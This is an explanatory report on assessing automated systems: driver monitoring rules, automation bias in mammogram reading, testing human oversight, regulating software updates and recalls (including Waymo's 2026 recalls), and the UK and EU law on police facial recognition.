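UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. Its introduction states that such systems may not follow every traffic rule in every country, but that the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". The regulation therefore relies on the driver's supervision, and it includes measures intended to make that supervision effective.

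The car has to check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and where the driver is looking. The original 2024 text sets limits for a driver who looks away and doesn't look back while the car is moving faster than 10 km/h.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done by then | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Warned the driver to look at the road | 181 metres |
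| 8 seconds | Made the warning more intense, with sound or vibration | 289 metres |
| 13 seconds | Told the driver to take control | 469 metres |
| 18 seconds | Started a manoeuvre to stop safely | 650 metres |

Manufacturers may design the system to intervene earlier. A driver who looks away can count as visually engaged again after looking back at the road for as little as 200 milliseconds. Manufacturers also need a way to deal with repeated glances away. If the car stops itself more than once because the driver isn't responding, the driver can't use the system again on that trip.

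These checks would have caught the safety operator in the Tempe crash, who was looking down at a phone. They are less useful when a driver watches the road but assumes the car will cope. The regulation acknowledges that monitoring can't directly assess "cognitive disengagement", and warns that drivers tend to supervise less as systems get better.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had drivers supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a large bag in the road, and the automated car did not avoid it. Reminders had kept the drivers' hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, and the researchers had explained the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking straight at it. They seem to have expected the car to react.

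A supervising driver can have less time to act than someone driving normally, because the driver first has to notice that the car isn't reacting. In the parked-van example, a car at 50 km/h reaches a pedestrian 20 metres ahead in 1.4 seconds. If the driver waits half a second to see whether the car will brake, the car covers seven of those metres in that time.

Drivers who have stopped supervising need longer still. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked people in a simulator to take over from an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Some would surely have been faster in an emergency, but such a wide range makes it hard to design for a typical driver.

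Crash data from public roads support the same conclusion. In 2024, NHTSA closed an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot, a driver assistance system. It had enough data on 109 frontal crashes to estimate when an attentive driver could have seen the hazard, and in 59 of them this was at least five seconds before impact. These figures don't show how often drivers prevented a crash, because crash records don't include successful interventions.

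### Reading mammograms

Medicine provides the best evidence that people and AI can work well together. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial, which enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, tested whether a program could safely replace some of that work. The program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on higher-risk examinations, marks on suspicious areas.

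The researchers assigned about 106,000 women at random to this arrangement or to the usual two readings.

| | With the program | Usual two readings |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

With the program, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The share of women who were recalled but did not have cancer was almost the same, at 1.5% with the program and 1.4% without it.

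Cancers diagnosed between screenings matter most here, because they include those that the screening missed. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new arrangement if it raised the rate of these cancers by no more than 20%. Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported in 2026 that the rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial met its goal but did not show that the new arrangement reduces these cancers. It also tested only one program, in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists, and some of the extra cancers found may never have caused harm.

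The program may have helped mainly by correcting the radiologists' mistakes, so the result does not show that the radiologists corrected the program's mistakes. A hospital would need a different experiment to find out whether its radiologists would notice bad advice.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves, and 12 of the 40 in the main part of the experiment were wrong.

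| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists had the image in front of them, so they did not depend on the suggestion for information. Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. The experiment compared right advice with wrong advice and did not test radiologists without advice, so some of these errors might have happened anyway. A real program should be wrong far less often than the 12 times in 40 in the experiment, which would give radiologists even more reason to trust it.

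One remedy is to make radiologists record their own opinion before they see the program's. This keeps the two judgements separate, but it takes time, and hospitals often buy such programs to save time.

### When oversight deserves credit

An assessor should credit a human check only to the extent that the maker can show it catches errors. Without evidence of how often people accept the system's wrong answers, the cautious assumption is that they always do, so the system is judged as if nobody were checking it. Training certificates and written policies are weak evidence, since police in New York had a detailed protocol and still arrested the wrong man.

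The most direct way to test human oversight is to plant errors and record whether people catch them. Airport security software already does this by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. A police force could add searches for people known not to be in the database, and a hospital could add old scans paired with wrong advice. Both would have to reveal each planted case before anyone acted on it.

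Reviewers would have to reject 60 planted errors in a row to show with 95% confidence that they accept fewer than 5% of such errors (the $3/n$ rule). The planted errors should be ones that the system really makes, and rare enough that reviewers don't start looking for them. The test also has to count correct answers that reviewers reject, because otherwise someone who rejected everything would pass.

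Makers of driver assistance systems can't plant hazards on public roads, but they could repeat Victor and colleagues' experiment on a track. Each driver can be tested only once, because a driver who has been surprised will expect another surprise. To show that fewer than 5% of drivers would crash, a maker would need to test 60 drivers without a crash.

A trial like MASAI is better still when outcomes are common enough to count, because it measures what happens to patients under the whole arrangement, so nobody has to estimate $e$ and $a$ separately. The result holds only for that arrangement, so a hospital that later gave each radiologist twice as many scans to read would need new evidence.

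Records from ordinary use can also help estimate $a$, the share of wrong alerts that officers act on. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, a UK government log, has separate columns for incorrect alerts and for interventions that followed them. Dividing the number of these interventions by the number of incorrect alerts gives $a$. One three-day deployment at the port of Holyhead scanned 2,038 faces and produced no alerts, so it provided no evidence about how officers respond to them.

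## Changes and monitoring after approval

Test results describe the tested version of a system. A driverless taxi may get new software many times a year, and a company whose software reads medical scans may retrain the software's neural network when hospitals buy new scanners. An approval can therefore remain in force after the version that the assessor examined has been replaced.

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Retraining the network would often count because it can affect accuracy, while moving a button on the screen would not.

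### Which old results still count

When engineers change one line of ordinary code, they can usually work out which functions depend on it. Retraining can change all of a network's weights at once, so adding pictures of snow to the training data could alter how a car responds to a child on a dry street.

Suppose that a detector misses the pedestrian in 100 of 10,000 test images. After retraining, it finds 70 of those pedestrians but misses 50 others that it used to find, so it now makes

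$$100 - 70 + 50 = 80$$

errors. The average has improved, but if most of the 50 new misses are children, the update has made the car more dangerous for them. Sijie Yan and colleagues call such new errors "negative flips" in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021). To find them, an assessor has to run both versions on the same images and compare the answers one by one.

Some of the older evidence survives.

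| Earlier evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Stopping distance on a test track | Still counts if the brakes and the braking software are the same |
| Validation of the simulator | Mostly still counts, because the simulator has not changed |
| Results of simulated runs | Engineers have to repeat the runs |
| The detector's miss rate | Engineers have to measure it again |
| A proof that small pixel changes do not move the output | No longer applies, because it concerns the old weights |
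| Miles driven without a serious crash | Weak evidence, but stronger if the new version makes nearly the same decisions as the old one |

Repeating a test takes little work once the labelled images exist, but passing becomes weaker evidence as the images are reused. If a developer tries 20 inadequate networks on the same test, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, if their results were independent. The real chance is lower because similar networks tend to make the same mistakes, but developers still need new test images from time to time.

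### A plan approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed way of handling such updates. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a new device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new submission for each one. The guidance originally covered only machine learning, but the final version covers AI software more broadly (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025).

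Suppose a program marks possible tumours on images from two makes of scanner, and its developer expects hospitals to buy a third make. The plan could have these parts.

The maker will add images from the third scanner to the training data and retrain the network. The program will still look for the same disease in the same kinds of patients.

The maker will test each new version on images from hospitals that supplied no training data. The new version must find at least 90% of tumours on the third scanner. On the older scanners, its detection rate must be no more than one percentage point below the original version's. If it fails, hospitals keep the version they have.

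The main danger of the change is that the network gets better on the new scanner but worse on the old ones. The maker explains how the second pass mark guards against this.

The second pass mark is hard to test unless both versions read the same images. Suppose that the maker has $n = 2{,}000$ images with tumours from the older scanners. Each version finds 90% of the tumours, but the new one finds $b = 30$ that the original missed and misses $c = 30$ that the original found. The difference between them is zero, and with 95% confidence the new version is worse by at most

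$$1.645 \times \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n} = 1.645 \times \frac{\sqrt{60}}{2{,}000} \approx 0.6 \text{ percentage points},$$

so it passes. If the maker had tested the versions on two separate sets of 2,000 images, the margin would have been about 1.6 points, and the same network would have failed.

The plan would not cover a version that reads children's scans, looks for a different disease or replaces the doctor instead of advising one. Those changes alter what the device is for, so the maker would need a new submission. Changing the plan usually requires one too. Without a plan, a maker needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

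The arrangement lets makers correct weaknesses quickly and requires them to choose pass marks before they know the results. But the FDA does not normally check each result before the update reaches hospitals, so it relies on the maker to run the tests honestly and withhold a version that fails. A plan also does not cover changes that nobody foresaw.

### The same change under other rules

The AI Act has a similar exception. According to the European Commission's text of Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. Most face-search networks do not learn in use, so the exception's wording does not cover them. Planned retraining probably does not require reassessment anyway, because the Act's definition of a substantial modification covers only unplanned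 changes.

The Act requires less detail than the FDA does. The provider must describe the planned changes and how the system will stay compliant, but the Act does not specify pass marks for the new version. If a supplier of face-search software assesses its own product, no outsider has to review the plan.

A police force can also change how a system performs by moving the threshold, without changing the network. If the supplier's assessment covered thresholds from 0.80 to 0.90, a move within that range was planned. A move to 0.70 could arguably be a substantial modification. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the provider's duties under the Act, so the police would then need a new assessment. The Act does not mention thresholds, so a court might disagree.

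UK law does not appear to require a new accuracy test when the police change a facial recognition algorithm or its threshold. Data protection law may oblige a force to revise its written risk assessment, but the force can do that without measuring anything. In 2024, police chiefs reversed the move to a stricter threshold for the Police National Database, and they did not need an outside assessor's agreement.

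UN Regulation No. 156 (2021) requires vehicle manufacturers to have a system for managing software updates. Before each update, the manufacturer must determine whether it affects anything the approval covers. If it does, the approval authority must extend the approval or grant a new one. Auditors check how the manufacturer makes the initial judgement. In the US, a manufacturer can install new driving software without federal approval.

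An update can also widen the conditions in which a car may drive. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants manufacturers to be able to make "incremental adjustments" of this kind without full recertification. That is reasonable for one small change, but several can add up to a large one. If a manufacturer raises a car's top speed from 40 to 65 mph in five steps of 5 mph, its braking distance from top speed grows to more than two and a half times the original. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new version with the last one they fully approved.

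### Crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. If someone dies or the car hits a pedestrian, for instance, the company has five days to report it. Crashes that only cause property damage above $1,000 go into a monthly report.

NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume* describes a crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. A Waymo taxi with no safety operator hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. The child suffered minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations.

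In May 2026, NHTSA sought permission to continue the reporting scheme for three more years. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency had streamlined the requirements to reduce the burden on companies and focus on critical information.

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in use as well as report crashes. The draft distinguished "significant" from "critical" occurrences and required both periodic reports and reports on particular occurrences. Manufacturers would have to supply data on fleet performance and determine the causes of problems.

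The Alliance objected to the thresholds for reporting an event. One was whether anybody needed "medical attention", which it argued could include getting a bandage from a pharmacy. It also thought detecting ambulances was an unreliable trigger. Another threshold was whether a vehicle had to be towed away, but a driverless car may need towing after a gentle bump that breaks a sensor. The Alliance preferred the thresholds in NHTSA's scheme, partly so that companies would not have to report the same event twice.

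Regulators need to hear about minor events as well as serious injuries, which are too rare to reveal a problem quickly. Some dangerous behaviour causes no crash at all, as Waymo's record in 2026 shows. The objection to duplicate reports is still fair, and whether a vehicle was towed is a poor measure of danger.

### Waymo's recalls

When a US vehicle maker finds a safety defect, it has to report it to NHTSA and provide a remedy, a process called a recall. If the defect is in software, the remedy is often an update. Waymo announced at least four recalls in 2026.

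| Recall | Vehicles | What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads, May | 3,791 | A car detected flood water, slowed down and drove on | Tighter limits on where and when the cars drive, until a permanent remedy is ready |
| Freeway construction zones, June | 3,871 | Cars entered construction zones in 13 incidents | New software, installed by 29 June |
| Closed freeway lanes, November | 4,488 | Cars entered closed lanes in 11 incidents | No freeway driving, until a permanent remedy is ready |
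| Police directing traffic, November | Apparently also 4,488 | A car lost sight of an officer whose signals it was following, and a collision followed | New software, installed by 6 November |

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the empty taxi in the flooding case was on a road with a 40 mph limit and detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but only slowed down. On the same day, 20 April, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. In effect, the company narrowed the operational design domain because it could not yet correct the software.

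NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes several attempts by Waymo to fix how its taxis handled construction zones. On 11 and 19 April, taxis in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones a total of six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding other hazards.

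Waymo restricted freeway driving again. Its next software update recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Remote staff could also help more if a car entered a zone. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and resumed some freeway driving on 25 June.

Nine days is a short time to gather evidence from the road. By the $3/n$ rule, the cars would have to pass 3,000 closures without a mistake to show that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. Waymo must have relied mainly on simulation and other tests, and these evidently did not cover everything. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury, so a scheme that covers only crashes would have missed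 all eleven.

#### California's freeway restriction

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the department acted because three taxis had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and another had tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Highway 280 the next day. The department saw an "imminent hazard" to construction workers because similar incidents had occurred in May. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) adds that the department believed the hazard had continued despite the earlier corrective measures.

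Waymo then stopped its driverless freeway service in other states too. It kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has given no date for a decision. In late November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

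The restriction does not contradict Waymo's much lower rate of injury crashes, because the comparison behind that rate excludes freeways. Even if it included them, a few dozen incidents without a collision would not change the rate.

#### School buses

An earlier recall raises the same doubt about remedies. American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo taxis that stopped or began to stop for a bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo reported that it had updated every affected car by November 2025.

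A year later, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 cars to find out whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the update (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the evidence included 19 violations recorded by schools in Austin and six reported by schools in Atlanta. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, which is encouraging, but children ride school buses much less in summer, and a violation can lead to a citation only if somebody sees it.

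### What the police count

Police can count the false alerts from live facial recognition cameras, but not the wanted people the cameras miss. The Metropolitan Police reported 10 false alerts among about 3.1 million faces scanned in the year to September 2025. Eight of the 10 involved Black people, which suggests a disparity, although 10 alerts are too few to measure it well.

UK law does not appear to require police to publish such figures, and searches of recorded images are much less transparent than the use of live cameras. A useful record would link each search to its threshold, its software version, the officer's decision and what happened to the suspect. Police could then see whether false matches became more common after a change to the threshold or software.

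The AI Act will require police in the EU to send the supervisory authorities annual reports on their searches of recorded images, but it does not require them to count false matches. Providers will have to monitor their systems in use and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. However, police will not have to give providers sensitive operational data. This protects investigations, but it may also prevent a provider from learning that its software led to the arrest of the wrong person.

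### Recalls of medical AI

Makers of medical devices in the US must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA. They also recall faulty products. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Branden Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and found 182 recalls, which involved 60 of the devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common reason, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

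Most of the recalls concerned devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, which here means testing on patients or their data. Such tests could plausibly have caught some of the faults, but the study does not prove it. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They may sell more units, giving users more chances to notice a fault, or they may be better at tracking complaints. A device may have no recalls because it is safe or because its users never discovered its errors.

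### Errors that nobody reports

If a system makes $N$ decisions, a share $e$ of them are wrong, and people notice and report a share $r$ of the errors, the expected number of reports is

$$N \times e \times r.$$

For driverless taxis, $r$ is high for injury crashes. At Waymo's published rate, 10 million miles produce about seven injury crashes. If a faulty update doubled the rate, there would be about 13. A count that high would occur only about 2% of the time if the rate had not changed, so the company would have good reason to investigate.

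Now suppose a scan-reading program examines 100,000 women a year, of whom 600 have cancer, and misses 12% of the cancers, or 72. A faulty update doubles that number to 144. If hospitals trace only one missed cancer in 50 back to the program, its maker will hear of one or two cases a year before the update and about three a year after it. The number of reports barely changes, even though this update harms far more people than the one in the taxi example.

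The maker could watch the program's output instead. If the program normally flags about 100 of 2,000 scans a week, or 5%, the weekly number will usually fall between 80 and 120. A week with 60 would suggest that the images, the patients or the software had changed. But the program can flag the usual number of scans and still pick the wrong ones.

Someone whom police question and release after a face search may never learn that software suggested them, so they have no reason to complain about it. An officer who notices the mistake may simply move on to the next candidate. Police can count these errors only if they record the outcome of every search, including those that produce no useful lead.

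Hospitals can count missed cancers by comparing the program's results with a national cancer registry, as screening researchers do. This finds cases that no patient or doctor has reported. Enough missed cancers can take two years or more to appear, and by then the maker may have replaced the version that missed them.

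## Rights questions that accuracy does not settle

A police force could count its mistakes by recording the outcome of every face search, but it could not tell from those records whether it should have run the searches at all.

People object to police face searches for two reasons. One is that the software makes mistakes. The other is that in some situations the police should not identify people, even if the software never makes a mistake. A more accurate system can make this second objection stronger.

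Human rights law deals with the second objection through necessity and proportionality. A measure is necessary if nothing less intrusive would achieve its purpose well enough. It is proportionate if its benefits justify the harm to people's rights. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the leading English judgment on live face recognition, uses a four-part test that covers both.

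1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Does the measure help to achieve it?
3. Could a less intrusive measure do so without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Is there a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

Accuracy matters most to the second question, because a camera can't help find people it doesn't recognise. It also affects the answer to the fourth, but isn't enough to determine it.

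### Everyone at a protest

Suppose 20,000 people march through a city, and police cameras identify faces without error. The police want to find three men suspected of a serious assault. They could compare each face with photographs of the three men and immediately delete everyone else's data. Or they could compare each face with the national passport database and store 20,000 names.

Both methods find the three men with an error rate of zero. The second fails the necessity test because the first achieves the same aim with far less intrusion. The second method also leaves the police with a list of people who oppose the government. The list is more dangerous because it is accurate, since anyone on it could plausibly deny having been there if half the names were wrong.

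In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated Nikolay Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression, even though the police had identified him correctly. In 2019 he had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. The police apparently used face recognition to identify him from pictures posted online and to find him in the metro a week later.

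Even the first method may keep people away, because marchers can't see which method the police are using. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, 38% of Londoners aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events with live face recognition. But people may not do what they say in surveys. In 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed the police to use face recognition to identify and fine people who attended banned Pride marches. More than 100,000 people reportedly marched in Budapest that June anyway, though nobody can count those who stayed at home.

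### Bridges v South Wales Police

South Wales Police used live face recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had captured his face twice, once on a shopping street in Cardiff and once near a defence exhibition. The software had not mistaken him for anyone. He lost his case in 2019, then appealed on five grounds.

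| Ground of appeal | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The use was not "in accordance with the law" | Succeeded | Officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where |
| The use was disproportionate | Failed | The potential benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor |
| The data protection assessment was inadequate | Succeeded | It assumed that the use did not infringe the right to privacy |
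| The lower court should have ruled on a policy document | Failed | The law requiring the document came into force after both occasions |
| The force breached its equality duty | Succeeded | It had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased |

The first ground concerned the rules, which must be clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. One watchlist for the shopping street contained 536 suspects, in effect everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. The force's documents also allowed it to include people it wanted intelligence on, which could mean anyone of interest to the police.

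Bridges argued that the court, in assessing proportionality, should consider everyone the cameras had scanned, not just him. The judges replied that a negligible effect does not become weightier because it happens to many people, and that the balance is "not a question of simple multiplication". This reasoning is persuasive for a scan that the software deletes at once and that changes nobody's behaviour, but less so for a protest, whose influence depends on its size. If each of 20,000 would-be protesters has a one-in-ten chance of staying at home because of the cameras, about 2,000 will not attend.

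The judges did not rule out that argument. Bridges had challenged two particular uses, and the judges accepted that it may be right to weigh the effect on everyone when someone challenges a general policy or a law. The lower court had also relied on the facts of those two occasions, when the police used the cameras openly, for a limited time and in a small area, to look for particular people. Few of those points would count in favour of storing the names of 20,000 marchers.

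#### The duty to investigate bias

Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must give proper thought to eliminating discrimination. The lower court rejected the complaint about the South Wales software because no one had shown that the software was biased. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the duty is meant to make an authority find out whether the software is biased. The duty applies before and during a trial of new technology, and the authority can't delegate it to a supplier.

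The force pointed out that an officer checked every match. The judges replied that people also misidentify faces, and that the force could not learn anything about bias in the software from this check.

The force also relied on an officer's analysis of 290 alerts, 208 of them false. Of the false alerts, 98.5% concerned people classed as "white north European". The force could not tell from this whether other people were more likely to trigger a false alert, because the software had deleted the data of those who walked past the cameras and the force did not know who they were. If 7% of passers-by were outside the "white north European" group, they were about a fifth as likely as people in it to trigger a false alert, but if only 0.5% were, they were about three times as likely.

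The supplier said that its training data was balanced but would not release the details. The judges found this refusal commercially understandable, but said it did not excuse the force, which could have had the software independently tested. They formally declared that the force had broken the law. According to the court's press summary, the force did not seek to appeal. The judgment did not stop the police from using live face recognition, because clearer rules and better tests could correct most of what the force had done wrong.

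### The challenge to London's policy

The next major case, the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), concerned the Metropolitan Police's policy of September 2024. The two claimants' complaints match the two objections. Officers stopped Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge after the software matched him to a photograph of his brother, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, feared that cameras at demonstrations would deter people from attending.

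Both argued that the policy gave officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The court dismissed the claim in April 2026. The policy allows live cameras only in crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations, or where intelligence suggests a wanted person is likely to be. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires officers to consider, before each use, whether the cameras might deter lawful protest.

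The claimants did not challenge the policy's proportionality or bring a claim under the equality duty. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025, and neither English case decided whether scanning on that scale is proportionate. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported on the day of the ruling that an appeal would follow.

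### Suspects found

The police and ministers can point to arrests. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025) reports 962 arrests by the Metropolitan Police in roughly the same year, for offences including rape. That is about one arrest for every 3,200 faces scanned, and almost 100 arrests for each of the 10 reported false alerts.

The best argument for the cameras is that the alternatives can be more intrusive. Without cameras, officers looking for a wanted man may stop several people who fit a vague description, whereas a camera checks thousands without delaying them. Victims have rights too, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights acknowledges, and a rapist who remains free is a danger to others.

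But an arrest count doesn't show how many suspects the police would otherwise have missed, because officers might have found some of them anyway. Arrests also don't always lead to convictions, and 962 arrests for a mixture of offences could include many minor ones.

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. Overall crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year. Nobody can tell how much of that fall the cameras caused without figures for similar areas that had no cameras.

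At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Even if the software was right each time, it led officers to stop 79 people whom they did not arrest. A lower error rate would not settle whether those stops were justified. Some people will think them a reasonable way to protect a crowd that includes children, while others will object that the 79 had served their sentences and were entitled to attend.

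### Everyone scanned

Civil liberties groups object mainly that live facial recognition cameras check everyone's identity to find a few people, whereas the police normally need a reason before checking someone. People can refuse only by avoiding the street, and they can't change their faces as they can a password.

They also worry about how easily the use can grow. The software now deletes unmatched faces, but it could be changed to store them without replacing the cameras. Some of the limits that made the Cardiff operations proportionate are already weakening, because fixed cameras like Croydon's can stay for months, whereas a van leaves after a few hours. The government is also paying to triple the number of vans. In the 2026 case, however, the High Court rejected the argument that live face recognition had become materially more intrusive since Bridges.

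Big Brother Watch's *Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) complains that police forces and companies have adopted face recognition without any specific legislation. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants a law that defines the technologies it covers by what they do, including any that profile people or infer information about them. Without that breadth, a police force that may not identify marchers could still use software to label them as angry. JUSTICE would apply the law to tax and benefits authorities as well as the police.

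### The planned UK law

Some regulators accept face recognition under strict conditions. William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras in England and Wales, considers live face recognition intrusive and in direct conflict with fundamental rights, but thinks legislation and effective oversight could allow the police to use it lawfully (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026).

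The government published its plan on 4 November 2026 and intends to put it into a Police Reform Bill, which had not reached Parliament when Webster commented on 17 November. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), it would apply to the police and other public bodies in England and Wales that use biometrics for law enforcement or certain safeguarding work. The main proposals are:

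- police may use face recognition only when it is proportionate and based on intelligence that wanted people could be in the area
- technologies must pass independent tests for bias by age, gender and race
- a code of practice will set rules for the police, and a separate code will cover businesses
- the new oversight body can, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

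The first condition may limit the police less than it seems to. Suppose that a watchlist has 15,000 names, and that each person has a one-in-10,000 chance of passing a particular station on a given day, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.9999^{15{,}000} \approx 78\%.$$

With 15 names it would be 0.15%. A force with a long enough watchlist could therefore justify cameras at almost any busy station, so the law would also need to limit who can be on the list.

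Webster asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether a technology is acceptable, and whether the oversight body will have enough resources. The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked in March whether wider use should wait for the new law. It also asked whether the police may use the new search software at settings where its bias is significant.

The data protection regulator continues to press police forces under the existing rules, and in August it called on them to follow its recommendations on data governance (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*). Scotland needs its own legislation, and its biometrics commissioner renewed his call for it in September (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Scotland's biometrics commissioner renews call for legislation*). On 25 November, the Home Affairs Committee announced an inquiry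 into whether police technologies deliver their intended benefits (*New inquiry*, 2026). The inquiry may produce better evidence than arrest counts.

### The EU ban and its exceptions

The EU starts from a prohibition. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, except where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

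- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying someone suspected of a listed serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

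The exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law allowing them, and a country may set stricter rules or allow no exceptions. Where an exception applies, the police must assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. For each use, they need permission from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. The court or authority can give permission only if objective evidence shows that the use is necessary and proportionate, with limits on time, place and the people sought.

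In an emergency, the police can start without permission but must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete the data and results. They must also notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use.

These rules would exclude much of what British police do. A watchlist of everyone suspected of any crime in the area would not qualify, and routine checks on registered sex offenders at a carnival probably would not either.

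The ban does not cover searches of recorded images. From December 2027, police will need permission, within 48 hours at the latest, to search recordings for someone suspected or convicted of a crime. They won't need it for the first identification of a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. The Act will forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. But if someone breaks a window during a march, the police have a link to a crime and may be tempted to identify everyone nearby.

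#### Approving a product and approving its use

The Act has a separate, broader duty to assess effects on fundamental rights, which also applies from December 2027. Public bodies must carry out this assessment before they first use most kinds of listed high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who could be affected, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

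| Check | What it covers | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment | The product's data, accuracy and other legal requirements | The supplier or an outside assessor |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | One organisation's plan for using the product | The organisation itself |
| Authorisation of real-time identification | One particular use | A court or independent authority |

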